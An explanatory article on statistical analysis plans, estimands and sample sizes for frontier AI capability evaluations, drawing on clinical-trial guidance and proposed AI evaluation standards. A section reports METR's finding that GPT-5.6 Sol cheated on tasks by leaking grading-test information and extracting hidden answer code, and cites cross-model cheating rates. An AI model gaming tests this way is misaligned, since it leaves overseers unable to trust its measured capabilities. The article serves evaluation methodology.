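# Statistical analysis plans and sample sizes for frontier AI evaluations

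## What a statistical analysis plan is and what it fixes in advance

A statistical analysis plan is a document in which researchers state, before they see any data from a test, what they will estimate, how many trials they will run, how they will analyse the results and which result will support which conclusion. The practice comes from clinical trials of drugs. Researchers have since proposed it for evaluations of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and especially for tests of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network. Developers and governments use these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so an error can lead to too few safeguards or to unnecessary ones.

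### Protocols and plans in clinical trials

A drug trial has a protocol, which describes the whole study, and an analysis plan, which sets out the statistics in technical detail. *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998) is the older model for both. It is the US Food and Drug Administration's edition of international guidance for drug applications in Europe, Japan and the United States. Under this guidance, investigators write the protocol, including the main features of the analysis, before the trial begins. They may finish the detailed plan later, but must do so before they break the blind and learn which patients received the drug. Until then they may look at the data without the treatment labels, check for outliers and gaps, and revise the plan. They record the dates on which they finalised the plan and broke the blind. Only analyses planned in the protocol or its amendments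 count as confirmatory. Other analyses are exploratory. They can suggest hypotheses for a later trial, but they cannot serve as formal proof that a drug works.

*SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) contains the current checklist for protocols, which has 34 items settled on after a survey of 317 participants and a meeting of 30 experts. Under it, investigators state for each outcome which variable they will measure, how they will aggregate it (as a median or a proportion, for instance) and when they will measure it. They also state every assumption behind the sample size, whose data enter each analysis and how they will handle missing data. They explain any plan to look at results midway or to stop early, and say where to find the analysis plan.

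In *Guidelines for the Content of Statistical Analysis Plans in Clinical Trials*, Gamble, Krishan and colleagues (2017) list 55 items for a statistical analysis plan to cover. These include the significance level, any correction for multiple tests and the fallback method if the main method's assumptions fail. Little such guidance existed when they began, and 21 of the 28 funders and regulators that answered their enquiry had none to offer.

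A complete document can still describe a bad study. Chan and colleagues warn that the investigators of a poorly designed trial could address every checklist item by fully describing the trial's defects. A clinical checklist also needs changes before it can be applied to AI evaluations, even if it mentions AI. Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, added 15 items for trials in which an AI system is part of the treatment, such as diagnostic software. Those trials test whether patients fare better rather than what a model can do.

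### Why late choices spoil the error rate

A test with a 5% error rate will wrongly report an effect in 5% of repetitions when there is no real effect. That rate applies only to a single procedure chosen without regard to the data. If there are no real effects, a researcher who runs ten independent tests at 5% each and reports the best one has a 40% chance of a false finding. Ten analyses of the same data overlap, so the chance would be lower, but nobody can calculate it without knowing which analyses the researcher would have tried had the data come out differently. Not knowing the error rate is a worse problem than the increase itself.

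Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts at a task, but the test software crashed in 4 of the failures, and one success depended on a hint accidentally left in the files. Evaluators can count the crashes as failures or drop them, and can count the doubtful success as a success or a failure. The four combinations give success rates of 10%, 12.5%, 15% and 19%, and each is defensible. Even an honest evaluator would find it hard to choose impartially between them after learning which figure would clear the model.

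Kahan, Forbes and Cro (2020), in *How to design a pre-specified statistical analysis approach to limit p-hacking*, propose five rules against this (p-hacking is the choice of an analysis for the result it gives):

- Fix the analysis before recruitment begins.
- Name one analysis as primary.
- Cover every aspect of it, including whose data count and what happens to missing values.
- Give enough detail for an outsider to run it, ideally as computer code.
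- Where the method depends on the data, use a rule that leads any two people to the same choice.

In their example of such a rule, investigators fill in missing outcomes with modelled values if more than 5% are missing, and otherwise analyse only the complete cases. They add that some of these rules can bias estimates even when the rules leave no room for judgement, so a fixed method is usually safer. The reviews of trial protocols they draw on found that 11–20% of protocols specified no statistical model for the main outcome, 42% named a model but left out essential detail, and 19% let investigators choose the final model after seeing the data.

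Writing a plan does not guarantee that anyone follows it. In *Evidence of unexplained discrepancies between planned and conducted statistical analyses*, Cro, Forbes and colleagues (2020) examined 101 trials from six leading medical journals and found a public plan for the main outcome in 89. Of those 89, 54 (61%) had at least one unexplained discrepancy between plan and publication, 22 (25%) had none, and 13 were reported in too little detail to judge. The team did not assess whether the discrepancies affected the results, and it counted some cases where the original plan was too vague to show whether the analysis had changed.

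The date of a plan also matters. Of the 46 trials with a separate analysis plan, only 9 had a version dated before recruitment. Unexplained discrepancies were more common in trials that published their plans before the results (74%) than in trials that released both together (47%). This may be because investigators had already written the changes into the plans they released with the results.

The timing has to be stricter for AI evaluations than in medicine. A test of a single model has no second group, so there are no group labels to hide, and anyone who reads the scored attempts has seen the result. The plan therefore has to be final, dated and preferably public before the first scored attempt. Evaluators who need to learn how often the software crashes can run a small pilot and leave its attempts out of the analysis.

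A plan allows exploration alongside the confirmatory test. The FDA guidance permits both in one trial as long as the protocol separates them. This matters for evaluations of dangerous capabilities because testers often find a working approach by improvising. One verified success found this way shows that the model can do the task at least once, but not how often it would succeed. A week of unplanned attempts without success is weak evidence that the model cannot do the task.

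### A frontier evaluation and its basic quantities

In a typical test of a dangerous capability, evaluators write a set of tasks, such as entering a small simulated network and retrieving a file. They connect the model to the tools it needs, such as a command line, and limit its time or the amount of text it may produce. Because a model's output usually varies from run to run, they have the model attempt each task several times. A program or a human grader marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The evaluators compare the results with a threshold set by the developer or a government body. A model that reaches the threshold receives safeguards such as restricted access or tighter security.

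The analysis estimates the success rate, the probability that a single attempt succeeds under a stated setup. Three successes in 20 attempts give an estimate of 15%, but the true rate may be quite different. A confidence interval shows by how much, and for 3 in 20 the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 38%. The 95% describes the method. Over many repeated tests, at least 95% of the intervals it produces would contain the true rate. Precision is how narrow the interval is, usually given as half its width, which here is about 17 percentage points. With 30 successes in 200 attempts, the estimate would still be 15%, but the half-width would fall to about 5 points.

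A decision based on a test can be wrong in two ways. Suppose the threshold success rate is 10%, and the evaluators will clear a model only if it fails all 20 attempts. A model whose true rate is exactly 10% will fail all 20 attempts 12% of the time, and clearing it would be a missed danger. A model with a true rate of 2% will succeed at least once in 33% of such tests, and the result would be a false alarm, which leads to safeguards the model doesn't need. Power is the probability that a test reaches a given conclusion when that conclusion is true, so this test has 67% power to clear the 2% model. These figures assume that the attempts are independent.

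### Which claim has to be disproved

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that researchers keep unless the data are hard to reconcile with it. In most research, the null hypothesis is that something is absent, such as a drug's effect or a model's capability. Researchers who fail to reject it have learned little, but readers of a safety test can easily mistake that result for evidence that the model is safe.

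A model that succeeds 10% of the time, exactly at the threshold, will fail all five attempts in 59% of five-attempt tests. Evaluators whose null hypothesis was that the capability is absent would then have no grounds to reject it, and a careless report would call the model safe. Fewer attempts make this outcome more likely, so this null hypothesis gives a developer who wants to release a model no statistical reason to test it more.

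To rule a capability out, evaluators have to start by assuming that the success rate is at or above the threshold, then collect enough evidence to reject that assumption. Five failures are not enough, because a model at the threshold produces them more often than not. Twenty are not enough either if the evaluators accept at most a 5% chance of missing the danger, because a model at the threshold has a 12% chance of producing them. The evaluators should then report the result as inconclusive. Under this approach, a small test delays the developer instead of helping, and the party that wants to say the model is safe has to produce more evidence.

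The choice of null also determines which error gets the stricter limit. By convention, according to the FDA guidance, researchers hold the chance of wrongly rejecting the null to 5% or less and accept a 10–20% chance of failing to reject it when it is false. If the null is "absent", the 5% limit applies to false alarms, and missed dangers get the looser limit, or none if nobody calculated the power. If the null is "present", the 5% limit applies to missed dangers instead, and false alarms get the looser one. In drug safety, the FDA considers a missed harm usually more worrying than a false signal.

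The same problem arises in trials meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an existing one. The FDA does not let investigators conclude that two drugs are equivalent because they found no significant difference. Investigators must instead fix a margin in the protocol, which is the largest difference they could accept, and show that the confidence interval stays within it. In an AI evaluation, the threshold rate serves as the margin. To rule out a capability, the upper end of the confidence interval has to be below the threshold.

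Flaws in such trials tend to favour the conclusion the investigators hope for. Patients who skip their medicine or drop out obscure the difference between two drugs and make them look equivalent. In a capability test, broken tools, clumsy instructions and short time limits all lower the success count and make the capability more likely to appear absent. Counting the four crashed attempts described earlier as failures is therefore cautious when evaluators want to show that a model has a capability, but incautious when they want to rule it out.

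Under the stricter null, a harmless model may fail the test because evaluators ran too few attempts, and running more may not be feasible for long or expensive tasks. The 5% limit is a convention, and the FDA accepts that other values may sometimes be preferable. Evaluators can therefore argue for a different limit, provided they do so before they see the results.

### The six entries of a plan

For a frontier evaluation, the clinical requirements reduce to six entries.

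| Entry | What evaluators fix in advance | Clinical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | The exact quantity they want to estimate: which tasks, which model setup, which events count as success | Outcome definitions in Chan and colleagues |
| Number of tasks and attempts | Both counts, the assumptions behind them, and when testing stops | Sample size and stopping rules in Chan and colleagues |
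| Clustering | Which trials share a source, and how the analysis allows for it | Differences between hospitals in the FDA guidance |
| Multiplicity | How many tests they will make, and any correction | Adjustment, or a reason for none, in the FDA guidance |
| Method of analysis | The estimate, the interval, and the treatment of crashed or missing attempts | Analysis methods and missing data in Gamble and colleagues |
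| Decision rule | Which result leads to which conclusion | Equivalence margins in the FDA guidance |

The estimand comes first because the other entries depend on it. A later addendum to the E9 guidance divides the definition of an estimand into five parts, and Gamble and colleagues expected it to influence what plans contain. The number of trials depends on the estimand and on guesses about the true rate. Since those guesses may be wrong, the FDA advises investigators to calculate the sample size under a range of assumptions.

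Clustering matters because related trials provide less information than the same number of independent trials. Evaluators who run twenty attempts at one network task learn much more about that task than about network tasks in general. Multiplicity arises when evaluators test several capabilities or check results repeatedly as they come in. The FDA prefers to reduce multiplicity by naming one main outcome before anyone applies a correction.

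The decision rule needs at least three outcomes. With a threshold of 10%, evaluators might commit to ruling the capability out if the whole 95% interval lies below 10%, ruling it in if the whole interval lies above 10%, and calling any other result inconclusive. They must also specify in advance what they will do after an inconclusive result. They could run another batch of attempts of a fixed size, with error rates adjusted for the second analysis, or apply the same safeguards as if the capability were present.

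## What the proposed standards ask evaluators to state

Several groups have published standards for AI evaluations that cover some of these six entries. Some standards concern what evaluators disclose after a test, and others concern what they decide beforehand. Disclosure can show readers that a test was too small, but it can't correct the problem. In March 2024, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), made an early attempt to specify a test in advance by publishing an example protocol for agent evaluations.

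### What evaluators report under STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for model reports, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its test results. The criteria apply to benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test chemical and biological capabilities. A report earns half a point on a criterion if it meets the stated minimum, and a full point if it also contains all or most of the further details. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for outside scrutiny only if it earns the full point on every criterion.

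Four of the criteria bear directly on sample sizes and conclusions.

| Criterion | Minimum (half a point) | Further details (full point) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | The number of unique questions or other items in the reported runs; for agents, the number of subtasks or another sign of the task's size | If the items came from a longer test, the length of that test and how evaluators chose the subset |
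| Uncertainty and number of runs | A confidence interval with its confidence level, a standard error or another suitable measure | The number of runs per model, with the uncertainty given in the text, a table or a clearly labelled graph |
| Rule-in and rule-out results | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | Which scores would count, a brief reason for them, and whether evaluators set them before or after the test |
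| Falsification | Which results or other evidence could have significantly changed the conclusion | Whether evaluators registered this interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party |

The criterion on the number of test items is easy to meet. Evaluators earn the full point if they run all of a ten-question test and state that it has ten questions. McCaslin and colleagues include the criterion because the number helps readers judge whether the test has enough statistical power, but evaluators don't have to make that judgement themselves or explain why they chose ten.

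The criterion on uncertainty lets evaluators choose which measure to report. In its example, a model has a mean score of 47.3% over ten full runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The meaning of such an interval depends on the estimand. If a model always gets the same 24 questions right on a 48-question test, all ten runs score 50%, and an interval calculated from the differences between runs has no width. That is correct if the evaluators care only about those 48 questions. If the questions stand for a whole field of laboratory knowledge, the result also depends on which questions the evaluators included, and the interval runs from about 36% to 64%. More runs would not narrow it. Evaluators could report either interval and meet the criterion.

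McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and maximum scores to be the most informative in most cases, since a single dangerous answer may matter more than the average one. But the maximum rises with the number of runs even if the model stays the same. In another of their examples, the mean score is 47.3% and the standard deviation is 8.2 percentage points. If the scores of separate runs follow a bell curve, the best of 10 runs would average about 60% and the best of 100 about 68%. Readers therefore need the number of runs to interpret a maximum, but evaluators have to report it only to earn the full point.

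The criteria are more thorough on the estimand. At a minimum, evaluators need to describe the capability and the kind of misuse they are worried about, the model version, the active safeguards, the prompting methods and tools, and the answer format. For full points, they also need to state limits on running time or text and, for tests of agents, what counts as success. These details would make up most of the first entry in a plan, although evaluators may write them after the test. No criterion explicitly covers crashed runs, but a general request for scoring details that could affect the results might include them.

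### Thresholds and the conclusions they support

McCaslin and colleagues say that evaluators should set rule-in and rule-out scores before they run a test, because doing so promotes impartiality. But a report earns the same point whether evaluators set the scores before or after the test, as long as it gives the scores, a reason for them, and when they were set. The falsification criterion similarly requires evaluators to say whether they registered their interpretation, but does not require them to have registered it.

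The standard is this lenient because McCaslin and colleagues wanted to avoid giving safety teams much more work than a rigorous evaluation already involves, and because they grade the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A badly designed evaluation can therefore earn full points if its defects are reported, just as a badly designed drug trial can satisfy the checklist of Chan and colleagues. Disclosure still helps readers, who can give a result less weight if they learn that the developer chose the threshold after seeing the score.

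A threshold set in advance may still leave the decision rule incomplete. In the example for rule-out results, evaluators registered that a score below 60%, the level of human novices, would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting skill. The example doesn't specify whether only the score or the whole confidence interval has to be below 60%. Suppose a model answers 28 of 48 questions correctly, or 58%, with a 95% interval from about 43% to 72%. This result is strong evidence if only the score has to be below 60%, but inconclusive if the whole interval does. For the whole interval to be below 60%, the model can answer at most 21 questions correctly, or 44%.

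The example does have another kind of safety margin. Its evaluators believe multiple-choice questions are much easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores just under 60% may still be far from dangerous. A larger sample would not strengthen that argument, because it depends on how well the test represents laboratory work.

Thresholds taken from human performance are uncertain too. In one example, 15 experts average 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 65% would be above the experts' measured average, but their true average might be higher than 65%. Evaluators must report the human score to meet the minimum, and must also report its uncertainty to earn the full point. If they have no human scores, they may ask experts to set a threshold. To support this option, McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2025 publication by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body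 of AI developers.

The example for falsification combines several results. Before testing, the developer told the British and American government institutes that it would move the model to a higher risk tier if at least three of five conditions held:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It improves the performance of novices by at least 30 percentage points.
- Testers get past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts.
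- Internal tests find a major increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel judges that a safe release needs stricter safeguards.

This rule is clear, and an outsider could check whether the developer followed it. Its error rates depend on how often each condition is met. Suppose a model belongs in the higher tier and each of the five conditions independently has a 60% chance of detecting this. At least three would be met only 68% of the time, so the rule would miss 32% of such models. To reduce that to 5%, each condition would need a power of about 81%. If a harmless model had a 5% chance of meeting each condition, the rule would produce a false alarm only about 0.1% of the time. These figures are illustrative, since the conditions would probably not be independent in practice, but they show that even an explicit, registered rule can miss dangerous models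 far more often than it raises false alarms. STREAM doesn't require evaluators to calculate either rate.

### Power, multiplicity and clustering

None of the 28 criteria requires a power calculation, and only the surrounding text mentions power. Besides the remark on the number of items, McCaslin and colleagues say evaluators should ideally use power calculations to decide how many people to recruit for a human baseline. In an appendix on uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance, they advise evaluators to be clear about what a study has enough power to show. The appendix is preliminary guidance and carries no points.

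The proposed standards have no multiplicity rule either. The nearest criterion covers variations on the main test, such as different safeguards or tools. Evaluators must report the results of major variations or state that they tried none, which McCaslin and colleagues hope will discourage selective reporting. But evaluators don't have to adjust for the number of variations. If they try eight setups and use the highest score, they are being cautious when they want to rule a capability out, but will tend to exaggerate what the model can do when they want to rule it in.

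No criterion covers clustering. One example is a test of 48 questions with an average of six laboratory steps each, or about 288 steps in total. Steps in the same procedure draw on the same knowledge, so a model that gets one wrong is more likely to get the next one wrong. An interval calculated as if they were 288 independent trials would be too narrow, but it could still meet the criterion on uncertainty.

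### Advice for the planning stage

*PREP-Eval* (2026), a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, requires evaluators to set clear goals, design the evaluation and write a project plan, then register all three before they test. Evaluators may return to an earlier stage after registration, but they document and justify what they change. This addresses the unexplained departures from plans that Cro and colleagues found in medicine.

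Carro and colleagues also expect one round of evaluation to lead to new goals and then to another round. That is statistically safe only if the new round uses new attempts. Evaluators who revise a threshold after the first round and apply it to the same data are doing exploratory analysis, even if they register the revision.

The most direct advice on sample size comes from the *Best Practice* document of July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The document is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks with automatic grading. The Network advises them to define precisely, before they start, what they want to measure and what they are leaving out. It also recommends using power analysis to check whether a benchmark has enough items, and choosing a number of items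 and trials that balances power against cost.

These evaluators usually can't write more questions, so their precision depends largely on which benchmark they choose. In the example of a model that always gets the same half of the questions right, evaluators would need 192 questions instead of 48 to halve the width of the interval. Running the 48 questions four times would take about as much computing power but wouldn't narrow the interval. The Network leaves open whether using versions of evaluations that need less computing power counts as good practice.

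A fixed plan can conflict with elicitation, which means finding prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's full ability. The Network allows evaluators to adjust prompts over successive runs, for example to reduce refusals, if they document each change and its effect. It also warns that elicitation can overfit to the test items and so exaggerate the model's general ability. Evaluators can address both concerns by adjusting the setup on a separate set of items, then freezing it before they run the attempts that count. The plan can also limit the time spent on adjustments or the number of changes.

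The Network excludes the interpretation of results from the document, so evaluators get no decision rule from it. The Network also excludes uplift studies and agent tests, although it says that many of the document's practices apply to agents too. For agent tests, it refers readers to METR's 2024 protocol, among other sources. Many of the dangerous capabilities that worry governments, such as attacking computer networks, have to be assessed with agent tests.

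The Network builds on work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which released the first public draft of a guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide has three parts, covering how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the evaluation, and analyse and report the results. NIST took comments until the end of March, and the Network was still citing the draft in July. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, covers statistical models for benchmark scores.

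NIST has since begun work on uplift studies. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it opened a draft, SP 2400-801, to comments from 24 November until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which is now in the name of NIST's AI centre.

*Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, covers benchmarks and uplift studies of general-purpose AI (GPAI). It groups its suggestions into design, implementation, execution and documentation, so they apply to planning as well as reporting. McCaslin and colleagues describe a 2025 checklist by Paskov, Byun and others that is probably this document. They say it includes registering the analysis in advance and specifying prompting methods and computing budgets.

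The table below compares STREAM with the six entries of a plan. "Required" means that evaluators need the item to earn full points.

| Entry | Status in STREAM | Related advice in other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Required | The Network recommends a precise definition before testing |
| Number of tasks and attempts | Required, but without a reason for the numbers | The Network recommends power analysis |
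| Clustering | Absent | The Network recommends varied items, to limit the effect of quirks they share |
| Multiplicity | Absent | Carro and colleagues require registration, partly to prevent selective reporting |
| Method of analysis | Partly required: a measure of uncertainty | The Network recommends checking automatic graders against human judgement |
| Decision rule | Score thresholds required; setting them in advance recommended | The Network excludes the interpretation of results |

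### Which texts bind anyone

STREAM, PREP-Eval and the RAND suggestions are proposals by researchers, and no developer has to follow them. NIST says adopting its practices is voluntary. The Network offers its document as support for outside evaluators, even though governments wrote it.

The European Union's AI Act sets evaluation requirements for providers of general-purpose models that present systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how providers can meet these requirements. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign commit to following it. Carro and colleagues note that signatories must carry out state-of-the-art evaluations relevant to the risk in question and use independent sources of information when designing them.

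Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter is the part on model evaluations. As the Network notes, it requires them to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. All three affect what a provider should plan:

- **Internal validity** means that a result is sound for the test itself. Too few attempts or a broken tool would undermine it, so it bears on the number of attempts and the treatment of crashes.
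- **External validity** means that a result also holds under real conditions, so it bears on the estimand. A provider that tests a model with a weak setup learns little about a determined user with better tools.
- **Reproducibility** means that another team can repeat the work and get a consistent result. For that, the team needs the full method of analysis, including the rules for dropping or rescoring attempts.

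Contracts could also make a plan binding. Carro and colleagues suggest that their protocol could serve as the requirements in an evaluation contract. A government or company commissioning a test could then require a registered plan, with a justified sample size and a decision rule, before paying for the first attempt.

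## The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol: defining what is measured

An analysis plan is of little use until it defines what the evaluators will estimate. In June 2026, METR got three very different results from one set of attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it tested before release. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model's interim submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests METR used for grading. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating for Sol than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

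METR calculated the model's "50% time horizon", a measure of how long a task it can complete, in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

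### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with 50% probability. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works, and models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's suite had 228 tasks in early 2026, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model attempts each task about six to eight times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the time a human would need. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to this one:

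p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the success rate, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds in 82% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 40% of attempts at 24-hour tasks.

The curve is least certain for long tasks. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, and only 31 were eight hours or longer. METR had timed humans on five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. In May 2026, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

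If a model succeeds more than half the time on 30-hour tasks, its horizon lies beyond the data and depends heavily on β. With a fitted success rate of 60% at 30 hours, the horizon is 59 hours if β is 0.6, 116 hours if β is 0.3, and about 1,700 hours if β is 0.1. After METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several informative long tasks, which probably explains why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

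### The five attributes of an estimand

The intervals do not account for the choice between the three methods, because each method estimates a different quantity and each interval covers the uncertainty about only one. The 71-hour estimate is above the 5–40 hour interval, and the 11.3-hour estimate is below the 13–11,400 hour interval.

Drug researchers separate such quantities by defining an estimand before they design the trial. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), an addendum to the E9 guidance, defines an estimand by five attributes, all of which have counterparts in a model test.

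| Attribute | Drug trial | Model test |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The patients the question concerns | The tasks the question concerns |
| Treatment | The drug, its dose and any background therapy | The model version, tools, prompts, limits and safeguards |
| Variable | The outcome recorded for each patient | The rule that marks an attempt as a success or failure |
| Intercurrent events | Stopping the drug, taking another medicine, dying | Refusals, some crashes, cheating |
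| Summary measure | A mean or proportion that investigators compare between groups | The single-attempt success rate, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, or a time horizon |

METR's records show how much the task population matters. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The estimated horizon of GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Random variation and new testing software contributed, but METR thought it likely that the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty. It accepted what it called a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a further METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated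 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The treatment, which here means the testing software and the version of the model, also matters. When METR ran its old tasks on the new testing software, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes and the estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Both changes were within the intervals, but METR also found that o3 scored significantly higher on the old software. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied both the final model and a "railfree" version. METR's summary does not define that term or attribute the three figures to either version. A government needs results with the safeguards on if it wants to know what an ordinary user could do, and results with them off if it is worried about someone who has removed them.

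A time horizon also depends on how evaluators measure human time. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The choice of success level matters even more. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success, but a little over one hour at 80%.

### Cheating as an intercurrent event

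An intercurrent event happens after treatment starts and affects what a measurement means or whether it exists. Suppose two patients take the same drug and recover equally well, but one also takes a second medicine. The second medicine may explain part of that patient's recovery, so the two results are not equivalent evidence about the drug. Similarly, two passing scores mean different things if the model solved one task and read the answer to the other.

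The FDA distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data, which are outcomes that would be meaningful but nobody collected. If the evaluators' server fails, the outcome is missing and they can run the attempt again. If the model deletes files it needs and crashes its own tools, the crash is an intercurrent event, because this could happen in real use.

The guidance describes five strategies for intercurrent events, and each answers a different question. Applied to cheating, they are:

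- **Treatment policy:** How often does the model get a passing score, whether or not it cheats?
- **Composite variable:** How often does it get a passing score without cheating?
- **Hypothetical:** How often would it succeed if it could not cheat?
- **Principal stratum:** How often does it succeed on tasks where it would not cheat?
- **While on treatment:** How much does it achieve before it starts to cheat?

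METR's standard method counts cheating on a task as a failure. This is a composite strategy, much like the FDA's example in which a patient who stops a drug because of its side effects counts as a failure. The result combines ability with behaviour. The method can underestimate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. It can also overestimate ability if reviewers miss some of the cheating.

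Counting cheating as success resembles the treatment policy strategy, though the comparison is looser because a second medicine changes the patient's health, while cheating may change only the score. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have to separate shortcuts that show a real ability from those that don't. A model that enters a network by a route the evaluators overlooked has shown a real ability if the same route could exist elsewhere, but a model that reads the answer from the grading program has not.

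Discarding the cheating attempts resembles a per-protocol analysis, in which investigators drop patients who departed from the trial's rules. It doesn't correspond to any of the five strategies. The FDA warns that a per-protocol analysis may be severely biased and may not estimate any relevant estimand. Evaluators who discard these attempts probably want the hypothetical success rate, but they get it only if the model, without cheating, would have done as well in those attempts as in the rest.

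Consider two invented models that can each solve a hard task honestly 30% of the time. The first decides at random, before it starts, to cheat in half its attempts. The second always tries honestly and cheats whenever it gets stuck. If cheating always produces a passing score, the three methods give these success rates:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Cheats at random | Cheats when stuck |
|---|---|---|
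| Count as failures | 15% | 30% |
| Discard | 30% | 100% |
| Count as successes | 65% | 100% |

Discarding cheating attempts gives the right answer for the first model but a useless one for the second. Counting them as failures, as METR's standard method does, gives the right answer for the second model but halves the estimated ability of the first. With a threshold of 20%, evaluators who used METR's method would wrongly clear the first model.

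AI evaluators can observe the hypothetical case by closing the loophole and starting over, which medical researchers can rarely do because they can't treat the same patient again from the beginning. The evaluators have to repeat every attempt at the affected task. If they reran only the attempts in which the second model cheated, its success rate would be 51% instead of 30%, because it would get a second chance whenever it had got stuck.

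Cheating also complicates comparisons between models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the probability of cheating on CheatBench, a test by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. Two equally able models that cheat at different rates could get quite different horizons under METR's standard method.

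The FDA uses the term "sensitivity analysis" for analyses that keep the estimand and vary the assumptions behind the estimate. METR did this in March 2026 when it fitted alternative curves to the results of Claude Opus 4.6, and the choice among reasonable methods changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol have different estimands because they treat cheating differently, and that treatment changed the result by a factor of 24. A plan should therefore settle how to treat cheating before choosing which curve to fit.

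### The same tasks or similar ones

Defining the population attribute also requires a choice between the tasks in the test and all tasks like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) calls a model's performance on the fixed set of test tasks its benchmark accuracy and its performance on all similar tasks its generalized accuracy. The same average score may be the best estimate of both, but generalized accuracy has the wider interval, as in the earlier example of the 48-question test.

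*Beyond the Singular* describes the two sources of variation as a two-level model: *Beyond the Singular* (2025) treats each question's success rate as a draw from a wider distribution, and each answer as a draw at that rate. Suppose evaluators run k attempts at each of n tasks. If w is the average variance of attempts at a single task, and σ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, the variances of the average score are:

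- Benchmark accuracy: w/(nk)
- Generalized accuracy: σ²/n + w/(nk)

The extra term, σ²/n, does not contain k, so more attempts leave it unchanged.

The effect is large when tasks differ a lot. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed third is 50%, σ² is about 0.17 and w is about 0.08. The 95% intervals then have these approximate half-widths:

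| Test | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, 6 attempts each | 4 points | 15 points |
| 30 tasks, 60 attempts each | 1 point | 15 points |
| 300 tasks, 6 attempts each | 1 point | 5 points |

According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy on a set of science questions but not in generalized accuracy. The report also uses mixed-effects models, which can narrow the interval for generalized accuracy but require further assumptions.

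Psychologists have long known that a finding about the items tested may not hold for all items of that kind. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) cites a thought experiment in which a researcher tests a particular selection of nouns and verbs, finds a significant difference, and wrongly concludes that it holds for nouns and verbs in general.

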